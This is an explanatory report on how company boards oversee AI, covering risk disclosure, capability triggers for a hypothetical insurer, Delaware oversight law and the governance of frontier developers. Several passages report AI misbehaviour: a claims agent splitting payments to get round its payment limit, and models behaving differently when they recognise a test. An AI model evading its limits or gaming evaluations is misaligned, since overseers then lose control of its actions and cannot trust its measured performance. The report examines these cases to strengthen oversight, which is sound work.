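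Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a confidence interval of 54% to 70%. The researchers based this estimate on the top 100 and a random sample of 100 from the other 900, counting each sampled company nine times. Companies in the top 100 acknowledged an average of 2.9 risks, compared with 1.1 for the top 1,000.

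The researchers compared these results with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts, who had rated how severe the harm from each risk could be by 2030. The table shows some of the 24 risks:

| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) | Among the experts' five most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% | No |
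| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% | No |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at hacking | 4% | 0.4% | Yes |
| AI misalignment (acting against people's goals) | 2% | 0.2% | No |
| Competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) | 0% | 0.9% | Yes |
| Power centralisation (control by a few owners of AI) | 0% | 0.0% | Yes |

Companies almost never acknowledged three of the five risks that experts considered most severe. Across the whole list, the rank correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16 (confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28), so there is no sign that companies acknowledged more severe risks more often.

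Companies were somewhat more likely to acknowledge risks to their own industry. For each extra point of vulnerability on the experts' five-point scale, the share of the largest companies that acknowledged a risk was 7.4 percentage points higher. Even so, companies in industries "extremely vulnerable" to a risk failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time. The experts' view of who should deal with a risk made no visible difference to whether companies acknowledged it. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because they were not listed on a stock exchange.

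The insurer's split payments are a small case of misalignment, since the agent acted against its owner's wishes. None of the 21 finance and insurance companies in the top 100 acknowledged misalignment as a risk.

This is some evidence that large companies underestimate AI risk, but it isn't strong. Some of the gaps are easy to understand. Power centralisation would mostly harm society, so a supermarket has little reason to discuss it in an annual report. The severity ratings are also expert opinions about the future and may be wrong.

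Public acknowledgement of a risk is an imperfect sign of how a company manages it. A company may handle a risk carefully and keep quiet about it to protect a competitive advantage or avoid criticism. Another may copy a warning from a competitor's report and do nothing about the risk. The researchers may have missed documents, although they invited 178 companies to correct the record and 16 replied. Companies may also have published more since.

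A company's measures against AI risks may have little connection to the risks it acknowledges. In the top 100, 71 companies reported some measure, but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging any of the 24 risks. Most of the others didn't link their measures to particular risks, so a reader can't tell whether the measures would work.

The Conference Board found that 83% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a risk in 2025. This figure may be higher than the 62% because the S&P 500 contains only large US companies, and because The Conference Board might count a general warning about AI that matches none of the 24 risks.

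Saeri and colleagues want large companies to report on a small common set of risks, plus others specific to their industry and role in AI, and to state which measure addresses which risk. The Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary reporting scheme, does not yet achieve this. Only 24 organisations submitted reports in its first round, and a company can still complete the revised version without naming any AI risk it faces.

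### Capability triggers for the insurer

A board can fill the gaps in a framework with capability triggers, which are measured levels of AI capability at which the company must take an action agreed beforehand. Frontier developers use them in their safety frameworks, and a deployer can use them on a smaller scale.

The insurer's table might look like this, with invented levels. It includes measures of the agent's reliability as well as of capability:

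| Measure | Level | Action | Responsible person | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on 300 past claims, tested monthly and after every model change | Below 83% | Staff approve every claim | Head of claims | Same day |
| Ways round the payment limit found in 500 staged attempts | One | The agent loses access to payments | Chief risk officer | One hour |
| Forged bills, made with the best available AI, that the agent accepts | Above 40% | Staff check every bill over £300 | Head of fraud | One week |
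| Newly published software flaws that the best AI model can turn into attacks | Above 20% | Staff install urgent updates within three days instead of 30 | Head of IT security | Two weeks |
| Correct decisions on difficult claims in a trial without payments | Above 90% for two quarters | Management proposes wider use of the agent | Chief executive | Next board meeting |

The last row is there because boards can also underestimate AI. Without that row, every trigger would push the insurer towards using the agent less, however good the agent became.

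In the real table, the insurer should put people's names beside the job titles and add deputies, since an agent can go wrong outside working hours. The person responsible must be able to act without asking anyone, but restarting payments should need the board's approval. IMDA suggests blocking agents' actions by default when their human supervisors can't be reached.

The board's job is to approve the levels and actions, and to hear promptly when the company reaches a level. It doesn't have to run the tests. It should also insist that any change to a level be made before the next result is known, because otherwise management will be tempted to change the level when it becomes inconvenient.

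### Gaming, false alarms and levels set too late

Staff who want to keep the agent running could test it on easy claims or adjust its instructions until it passes. NIST warns that people can game such measurements. Even when no one is dishonest, the choice of evidence shown to assessors can change the result. Naik and colleagues had AI models rate 30 publicly available agents on how well their builders had made them reliable and safe. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 ratings stayed the same. When the researchers changed the evidence, only 11 of 22 ratings stayed the same.

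Internal audit could therefore choose the test claims, keep them secret from the team that runs the agent and replace some of them every quarter. This won't remove the problem entirely, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Reviewing samples of its real decisions is a useful check.

False alarms are easier to calculate. Suppose the agent's true accuracy is 85%, above the 83% trigger. It would still score below the trigger by chance in about 15% of tests of 300 claims. With twelve monthly tests, the insurer would have an 85% chance of at least one false alarm a year. After a few of these, people might start ignoring the trigger.

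The insurer could require a second test, on 300 different claims, before it acts. That cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 23% a year, but it also makes the trigger less sensitive. If the agent's accuracy had fallen to 80%, the chance of detecting this would drop from 89% with a single test to 79% when a second test has to confirm the first.

The better rule depends on what the mistakes cost. With the earlier figures of £40 saved on each correct decision and £200 lost on each wrong one, the agent earns £4 per claim at 85% accuracy and loses £8 at 80%. It handles about 920 claims a week, so pausing a good agent for a week costs about £3,700, and running a bad one for a week costs about £7,400. The insurer can therefore accept some false alarms here. For the payment limit, it shouldn't wait for a second test, because one success may lead to many more.

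The insurer can pause its agents without much disruption only if staff can still settle claims themselves. IMDA warns that people may forget how to carry out a process by hand once agents have taken it over. The insurer could have employees settle a share of claims by hand every month, which would cost something but keep the emergency plan realistic.

The hardest problem is setting the trigger low enough to leave time to respond. Suppose new identity checks take three months to install and the relevant AI capability doubles every four months. By the formula for stale estimates, the trigger for installing them must be 2^(−3/4), or about 60%, of the level at which the old checks would fail. The insurer can only guess at that level, so it should set the trigger even lower if the new checks are cheap.

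Even a cautious trigger level can be reached too late when capability jumps. In OpenAI's test on recent software flaws, the score rose from 5.5% to 39.0% between one model and the next, so a trigger at 20% would have given no warning before the stronger model existed. For risks like this, the insurer could act when a developer announces that a new model has crossed a danger threshold. Staff would then start installing updates faster that day, without waiting for the company's own monthly test.

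## What the law and shareholders can demand of directors

The insurer's capability triggers are voluntary, but its directors also have legal duties. The most discussed duty of oversight comes from Delaware, the state where about two-thirds of the largest US companies are incorporated. A company's place of incorporation determines its directors' duties, wherever its head office is, so Delaware's judges set the minimum standard for most large US boards. That standard is low and mainly concerns directors who ignore serious risks. It gives shareholders little recourse against a board that expected too much profit from AI, and even less against one that was too timid to use it.

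### The Caremark duty

The duty is named after a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over improper payments to doctors. Directors can breach it in two ways. The first is to make no real attempt to set up a system that reports important legal risks to them. The second is to have such a system but knowingly fail to use it, for example by ignoring a red flag, a warning that clearly calls for action.

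Both branches require bad faith. Careless or foolish directors are not liable under this duty unless they also knew they were failing to do their job. Directors rarely record that knowledge, so judges have to infer it. According to Shapira (2025), in *Conceptualizing Caremark*, judges consider how central the risk is to the company under the first branch, and how clear the warning was and how directly it relates to the later harm under the second. Shapira adds a related type of claim, named after the coal company Massey Energy, against directors who approve a plan to make money by breaking the law.

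Shareholders usually bring these claims in a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The board normally decides whether to sue, so shareholders must first show, with specific facts, that at least half the directors could not make that decision impartially, often because they would probably be liable themselves. Many claims fail at this stage, before anyone has testified.

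In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that executives also have a duty of oversight. According to *2024 Caremark Developments*, they essentially have to report red flags to their superiors or the board, particularly in their own area of responsibility. If the insurer were a Delaware company, its chief risk officer would risk breaching this duty by keeping quiet about a serious problem with the claims agent, even if the board had never asked.

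### Marchand v. Barnhill and risks central to the business

For two decades courts dismissed nearly all Caremark claims. That began to change in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people.

Blue Bell's management reported to the board on operations, but no rule required it to report on food safety, and management decided whether to raise the subject. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was central to its business. According to JD Supra's summary of the ruling, Delaware's Supreme Court held that leaving such reports to management's discretion was not enough when compliance was "essential and mission critical".

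The ruling did not remove the requirement of bad faith. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stressed that the facts of the case were unusual and said that a Caremark claim was still perhaps the hardest to win in company law. But judges now ask specifically what directors did about the company's most important risks, and a board with no answer has a problem. Shapira found that courts had also become more willing to let shareholders see internal documents, which makes it easier to discover that a board had no answer.

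### Teligent, eXp and Boeing

Three recent rulings show the current limits of what the law can demand of directors. All three came before any trial, so the judges decided whether the allegations were strong enough for the case to proceed, not whether they were true.

Teligent was a drug company that went bankrupt. According to the complaint, it had for a long time no board committee responsible for compliance with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, and no procedure requiring management to report FDA problems to the directors. In September 2025 the court let the claim under the first branch go ahead. According to a summary on Mondaq, a system in which management chooses whether and when to report does not meet the minimum.

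The court dismissed the claim under the second branch, although some FDA warning letters had reached the board. The directors did not seem to have understood how much the letters mattered, and people cannot consciously ignore a warning they haven't understood. A poor reporting system can therefore protect directors from a claim under the second branch while exposing them to one under the first.

In January 2026 the court allowed claims to proceed against some directors and executives of eXp World Holdings, an estate agency group, over reports of sexual assault by its agents. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes the allegation that the chief executive hid credible reports from the board and kept accused agents because they brought in a lot of money. Directors who hear of such reports must respond in good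 faith, and a token response may not be enough.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Shareholders sued, and the case ended in a $237.5 million settlement and a new board committee on safety. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed its bolts to make a repair and had not put them back. Shareholders sued again, arguing that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags, but the directors won.

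The judge, Zurn (2026), dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* in August. The board's safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, about once every six weeks. The full board discussed safety at every meeting, and the company aimed to report serious incidents to directors within 24 hours where practicable. In October 2023 the board had approved a $100 million investment in the struggling supplier that made most of each 737 MAX. None of the reports warned of continuing violations of law or of a disaster the board had to prevent, and many had nothing to do with the missing bolts.

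Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) derives a test from the ruling. A red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company and be closely related to the harm that follows, and the directors must have consciously ignored it.

Boeing's reporting system was far better than the one alleged at Teligent, but the two suits also had to meet different legal standards. A bankruptcy administrator sued on behalf of Teligent itself, so he didn't have to show that its board was unfit to decide whether to sue, and his claims only had to be reasonably conceivable. Boeing's shareholders had to allege specific facts showing that their board was unfit to make that decision. Comparing only the outcomes would therefore overstate the effect of the directors' conduct.

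### The Meta and Blue Bell trials

Hardly any Caremark claims have reached trial, because defendants usually win early or settle. One that did was against Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders of Meta, over the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data. It settled one day into trial in July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) put the amount at stake at $7 billion.

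The Blue Bell case did go through a full trial, which ended in late March 2026. The directors had testified in February, eleven years after the outbreak. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as very likely, but reported that their testimony about how the company monitored red flags had surprised the court. The court does not appear to have published a decision by early December.

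Whichever side wins, the decision should show what a judge counts as bad faith after witnesses have been cross-examined and the court no longer has to accept the shareholders' account as true. It may also affect where companies incorporate. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* said that a ruling friendly to boards could help Delaware compete with Nevada and Texas, while one friendly to shareholders could make it harder for Delaware to compete.

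### Applying the duty to AI

No Delaware court appears to have ruled yet on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI. In *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (June 2026) were still predicting how judges would apply existing principles. They point out that a company will find it harder to show regulators and courts that it has fixed a problem when nobody can tell why the model behaved as it did.

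The first suits have come in California instead. In November 2026 a shareholder sued Alphabet's directors in federal court there, alleging that they ignored red flags about Google's AI. According to the complaint, Alphabet misleads the public and trains its models unlawfully on creative works, images and voiceprints, which has led to many costly lawsuits (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). A similar suit in August accused Apple's directors and executives of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop AI (Konnath, 2026, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*).

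These are allegations, and neither court has decided whether they are true. The Alphabet complaint resembles a red-flag claim and the Apple one a Massey claim, since it describes an unlawful business strategy that the directors knew about. Alphabet is a Delaware company, so the California court would normally apply Delaware's law to its directors' duties. Apple is incorporated in California. Both suits concern copyright, and the Alphabet one also concerns biometric data such as voiceprints, so each plaintiff can name a law that the company allegedly broke. Neither depends on whether the directors knew how capable the models were. (Musk's suit against OpenAI, for all it revealed about that board, was not a Caremark case either.)

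Suppose the home insurer were a Delaware company. Because an insurer's core business is paying claims, a court could well treat lawful claims handling as mission critical. The board reviews AI once a year, using papers written by management, and has no rule on which problems with the agent management must report. This arrangement is uncomfortably close to the one in Teligent. A short rule requiring management to report, within a fixed number of days, any sign that the agent is breaking the law would remove much of the legal risk.

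The nine split payments are a weaker basis for a lawsuit, even if the directors received the engineer's letter about them and did nothing. The agent had got round a limit and the insurer had lost a little of its own money, which is not a clear sign of illegality or impending disaster. If a regulator later fined the insurer because the agent had refused thousands of valid claims, the letter would have had little to do with that harm. Shareholders would have a much stronger case if internal auditors had twice told the board that the agent was unlawfully refusing claims from disabled customers and the directors had left it running.

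Companies also use AI to monitor transactions and filter complaints, so it can determine which warnings are raised at all. Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that directors cannot have consciously disregarded a warning the software never raised, but that ignoring signs that the software has stopped working can count as conscious disregard. If the insurer's fraud filter went from 40 alerts a month to three, this could equally mean that fraud had fallen or that the filter no longer recognised forgeries. Matera treats a declining alert rate as a possible red flag in its own right.

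Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) adds that directors overseeing AI have no safe minimum to aim for, whereas a listed US company's audit committee, for example, must have a charter and independent members. If a board leaves AI to separate controls in each department, those controls may not form a system that reports to the board.

### Business risk or only breaches of law

Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers business risks or only the risk that the company breaks the law. Shapira lists this as an open question. The answer matters for AI because an AI agent can ruin a company without doing anything illegal.

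Recent rulings favour the narrower reading. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company through which Russian hackers had reached thousands of customers. The full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the attack became known. The judge considered this poor oversight but not bad faith, and noted that the company had broken no cybersecurity law. The state's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal.

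Under a 2026 ruling about the financial firm B. Riley, shareholders also cannot use Caremark to second-guess failed investments or to blame directors for another company's misconduct, according to Sidley's *Caremark Claims Limited* (2026). The insurer's directors would therefore probably not be liable for losing money on a bad AI supplier, or for the supplier's lies about its tests.

The argument for this reading is that companies exist to take risks, and a judge who knows that a venture failed will easily find warnings in hindsight. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that directors make informed judgements about how much business risk to take but have no discretion to disobey a clear legal requirement.

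On the other hand, the court in Boeing mentioned a risk of serious corporate trauma alongside violations of law, so a warning of disaster might count even if nobody had broken a rule. Matera likewise thinks AI can become critical to a company in its own right, especially where it does compliance and safety work. A bank whose AI system is its only defence against money laundering can't sensibly treat that system's failure as an ordinary business risk.

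The broader reading has some support, but relying on it today would be risky for a shareholder. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, see the latest case as a step towards less liability. Directors' exposure will grow mainly as legislators write more specific rules about AI. California's new rules on automated decisions, as Akin Gump describes them, recognise human involvement only if the reviewer understands the system's output, analyses it independently and has authority to overrule it. A board that knew its reviewers approved everything they saw would now be disregarding a fairly clear legal standard, whereas before the rules it would only have been running a sloppy process.

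### Whether the duty rewards paperwork

Boeing's shareholders had received many internal documents and filled 95 pages of their complaint with routine reports to the board. The judge thought their theory would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty, and agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Punishing boards for asking questions would be perverse because directors would ask fewer.

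But a board can also learn that keeping extensive records protects it from liability. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, recommend using detailed records of an engaged board to defend against such claims. They work for the firm that represented Boeing, and their advice is good for a defendant but less relevant to safety. Boeing's directors had expertise, a committee, frequent meetings and many reports, and the plane still left the factory without its bolts.

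Shapira defends the doctrine on this point, arguing that one purpose of the red-flag branch is to combat "cosmetic compliance", meaning programmes that exist for show. A board that has a reporting system and ignores clear warnings from it can lose in court. But this only helps when the warnings are clear enough to count. Directors who read "85% accurate" every quarter and never ask how staff measured it are failing in a subtler way, and their oversight would probably look engaged in the minutes.

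Minutes have become more important and perhaps less reliable. Since Delaware changed its law in 2025, shareholders who want to investigate a company can usually get only its formal records, such as minutes and board papers, and not directors' emails. Many of the directors in OnBoard's survey use AI to write or tidy up the minutes, and an AI system can describe careful consideration when the board voted with almost no discussion. A record of a director's question, management's answer and the date on which someone checked that answer would be better evidence, and harder to produce without having done the work.

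### Why an honest mistake rarely creates liability

If the insurer were a Delaware company, its directors would have three protections against personal liability for the £80,000 they lost by sincerely overestimating the claims agent's accuracy.

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. Delaware law also allows a company's charter to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith. Directors may also rely in good faith on experts and executives. Matera warns that this reliance has to be informed, and that a board which adopts an AI system and never reviews it may have little protection. One wrong estimate based on a respectable test falls far short of that kind of neglect.

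The table gives the probable result for four situations, assuming the insurer's charter contains the usual exemption. The last column refers to the British duty of care, which a director can breach without acting in bad faith.

| What the directors did | Caremark claim in Delaware | Duty of care in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Read a fair test report, overestimated the agent and lost money | Almost certain to fail | Likely to fail |
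| Turned down a good agent because of an old failure | Almost certain to fail | Likely to fail |
| Never arranged for anyone to report on whether the agent obeyed the law | May succeed under the first branch | May succeed |
| Heard that the agent was breaking the law and left it running | Strong claim under the second branch | Strong claim |

The judge in the original Caremark case defended the high bar for holding directors liable by arguing that it makes qualified people more willing to join boards. This matters for AI because very few directors know much about it, and experts could easily decline a seat that might cost them their savings. But the high bar also means that Delaware law puts almost no pressure on directors to estimate AI capability well. The law requires them to try to find out about the gravest legal risks, and a board can meet that requirement while being badly wrong about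 everything the AI agent does.

### Stricter duties in Britain, Australia and the European Union

The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires more. A director must show the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person who knows both what anyone in that role should know and what this director actually knows. An ordinary non-executive director of the insurer does not need to be able to test a model, but one the board recruited as an AI expert must meet an expert's standard. A British company also cannot exempt its directors from liability for negligence, whereas a Delaware company largely can.

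British courts have required directors to understand the business they run. In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings bank by hiding losses of £827 million. Executives had accepted the large profits he reported from supposedly almost risk-free trading. A judge later disqualified three of them from running companies, holding that directors must maintain enough knowledge of the business to do their job and must keep supervising work they delegate. When an AI agent reports surprisingly good results, directors should ask where the money comes from, as the Barings executives should have asked about Leeson's profits.

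Shareholders rarely enforce the British duty, because they need a court's permission to sue on the company's behalf and may have to pay the other side's costs if they lose. In finance, regulators are more likely than shareholders to take action. After the TSB migration failed, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not supervising the supplier properly. It didn't have to show that he had acted in bad faith.

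Australia has gone furthest in requiring directors to read their board papers. In 2011 its Federal Court found that directors of the property group Centro had breached their duties by approving accounts that misclassified about A$2 billion of short-term debt. The directors cited the volume of material they received, but the judge answered that a board can control how much information it gets. Directors who relied on a chatbot's summary of a 220-page board pack could expect a similar answer.

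The Star Entertainment ruling of March 2026 shows the limits of this approach. Australia's corporate regulator had sued former directors and executives of the casino company over their handling of money-laundering risks. The court found that the former chief executive and the former top lawyer had breached their duties, but it rejected the case against the non-executive directors. Although directors can breach this kind of duty without acting in bad faith, it doesn't make part-time directors answerable for everything management knew.

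The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It makes the management body, which in many companies is the board, ultimately responsible for risks from information technology. Members must keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training. The EU's NIS2 directive covers other important sectors such as energy, transport and health. Management bodies in those sectors must take training and must approve and oversee cybersecurity measures, and they can be held liable for breaches of these rules. The details vary by country because NIS2 works through national laws, which many countries were late to pass.

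An insurer in the EU would have to treat its claims agent as part of the technology that DORA covers. Its directors could no longer say that they left such things to the IT department. Neither law sets a test of what they must understand, however, and "training" can mean an hour of slides from management. These rules are therefore more likely to correct complete ignorance of a risk than a confident wrong estimate. They also concern resilience and security, so they do nothing for a board that underestimates what AI could earn. (Separate laws aimed at frontier developers add duties for the companies that build the strongest models.)

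### Proxy advisers and shareholder votes

Shareholders can vote against a director without proving bad faith. Many large investors take voting advice from the proxy advisers Glass Lewis and ISS. In its 2026 guidelines, quoted by Akin Gump, Glass Lewis wants every company that develops or uses AI to disclose the board's role in overseeing it and how the company keeps directors informed about it.

Under a policy introduced in 2025, Glass Lewis may recommend voting against directors responsible for weak oversight of AI if it has already caused shareholders material harm. It will not normally oppose a director for poor disclosure alone. ISS generally judges shareholder proposals on such subjects case by case. Both approaches leave investors to notice problems that have not yet done damage. Glass Lewis also said in October 2025 that it planned to stop offering a single standard voting policy from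 2027, which would weaken any common expectation about AI.

Shareholders can also put their own proposals to a vote. In 2024, proposals for reports on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines for AI won 37.5% of the vote at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix. A proposal that Amazon create a board committee on AI won about 10% that year. Investors seem to want information about AI more than changes to the board, but three votes at very different companies are weak evidence, and views may have changed since.

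Votes on shareholder proposals are usually advisory, so a board may ignore even a majority, though boards dislike losing them. According to Akin Gump, a 2023 proposal at the bank Wells Fargo for a report on preventing harassment and discrimination won about 55% of the vote.

US rules now make it easier for companies to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has said it will not respond to most companies' requests for its view on exclusions during 2026. In November the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School's site on corporate law, listed a report that an end to the federal rule on shareholder proposals was looming. If the rule ends, shareholders in most companies would depend on state law and the company's own rules to get a question about AI onto the ballot.

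### False claims about AI

A company that exaggerates its AI can face legal action even if its board has met the Caremark duty. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when people in the Philippines and elsewhere did most of the work by hand.

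In these cases, the technology was missing or barely worked. Directors are more likely to meet subtler cases, where a real system performs worse than the company suggests. In October 2026 an investor sued over Google's statements about its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag* (Varona, 2026) reports the allegation that chief executive Sundar Pichai made the model seem on track while its training results were disappointing. The court has not yet tested this claim.

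The CLS Blue Sky Blog's autumn listings include reports of a surge in AI-related investor lawsuits and of SEC scrutiny of companies' AI disclosures. They also include a report that SEC enforcement cases had fallen to a record low, so private lawsuits may be the greater risk for now. In December 2025, an SEC advisory committee made a nonbinding recommendation that companies define what they mean by AI, describe any board oversight of it and, where it matters to investors, explain how they use it.

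An honest overestimate is a better defence against a charge of deliberate fraud than against those SEC charges that require only carelessness. Suppose the insurer's annual report called its claims agent "highly accurate" while the board pack put its accuracy at 85%. The directors might sincerely think 85% was high, but they would still have trouble explaining why they left out the number. Investors sue over exaggeration much more often than over modesty, so the risk of being sued is one of the few legal pressures that push directors towards lower, more careful estimates of what AI can do.

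### AI exclusions in directors' insurance

Most directors who face such suits never pay anything themselves. A Delaware company can cover its directors' legal costs in a derivative suit but generally not the damages, because it would then be paying itself. Insurance covers what the company cannot. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) notes that insurers have funded settlements of oversight claims for many companies, whereas Blue Bell had little cover.

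Some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for directors' policies and other liability cover. It would remove cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, and it specifically lists inadequate AI policies or training and the company's statements about AI. The exclusion would therefore apply to nearly everything a shareholder could accuse a board of concerning AI. It is unclear how many policies now contain such wording, and a large company can often negotiate to have it removed.

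Even without an AI exclusion, a policy may not pay for deliberate wrongdoing. Akin Gump expects the eXp ruling to cause more coverage disputes, because when a claim alleges bad faith, the insurer can argue that the policy doesn't cover the conduct. Insurers may also examine companies more closely before insuring them.

A practical step for the home insurer's directors is to read the exclusions in their liability policy before it renews. If AI is excluded, they are not insured for their supervision of the claims agent. If it isn't, the underwriter will probably ask how often the agent is wrong, who can switch it off and when the board last reviewed it, which the directors should know anyway.

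## How the boards of frontier AI developers oversee their own models

Directors of a frontier developer have to judge a model before anyone outside the company has used it, whereas the home insurer can check its supplier's promises against outside tests, other customers' experience and its own past claims. The developer's staff design the tests, run them and choose which results to report, and the executives who want to release the model usually present those results to the board. If staff and executives have both misjudged the model, customer complaints can't reveal the mistake until the model is on sale.

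A model can also cause harm before its release. Developers run new models internally for weeks or months, sometimes with the safeguards off so that testers can see everything the models can do. The people harmed may have no dealings with the company, and Anthropic gave this as a reason for changing its own governance. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but the public can't. Only shareholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors.

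OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Each has given power over its board to a separate body that is meant to put that purpose first.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business. It holds special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The current rules date from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised and the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object. In return, OpenAI made the commitments listed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware secured similar commitments, including advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*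 (2025).

The company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over what the company does about safety, and it can stop a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the board's regular papers, but cannot be one of its directors.

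Most decisions start below board level. Under OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. Leadership can also decide without the group, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2026), though the board may reverse the decision. In its 2024 *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI promised the committee regular reports on its technical assessments of current and future models and on the findings of its post-release monitoring, and promised the full board periodic briefings.

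Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified at the Musk trial that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's reorganisation, counts this in the company's favour but points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The committee may have caught a danger that management had missed or been waiting for late paperwork.

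### Overlapping directors and Paul Christiano's appointment

The Foundation is supposed to control the company, but almost the same people sit on both boards. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site's review of the agreement's first year, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also directors of the company. These nine must put the mission first when they act for the Foundation, but when they act for the company they must weigh it against investors' interests on everything except safety. The agreement requires them to take yearly training on these duties, which may help them recognise the conflict but doesn't remove it.

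Some directors also do business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor chairs both boards and runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The head of a bank has good reasons to want safe models but might also want new ones quickly. Under the agreement, the company's board decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

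Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The agreement required a second such director within a year, and Paul Christiano became the second on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he sits on the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

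He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. He will recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so the government will lose an evaluator. Before that, he was one of the first trustees of the body that now appoints most of Anthropic's directors. Few people outside the companies that build frontier models can judge one, and the same people repeatedly fill these oversight roles.

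In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, which is an unusual statement from a new director. He puts the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and calls these figures subjective. He also asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify, and says his joining is not an endorsement. A committee that includes Christiano is less likely to underestimate what a model can do, but it still depends on management for the facts.

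Part-time directors need their own staff to check those facts. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it has hired staff to make grants. At the trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The agreement requires the company to lend the Foundation any staff it reasonably needs, free of charge, but those staff would be checking their own employer.

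### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The Trust holds special shares that let it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the number of directors it can elect has grown in stages. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. That gave the Trust's appointees a majority of the seven seats, according to Anthropic.

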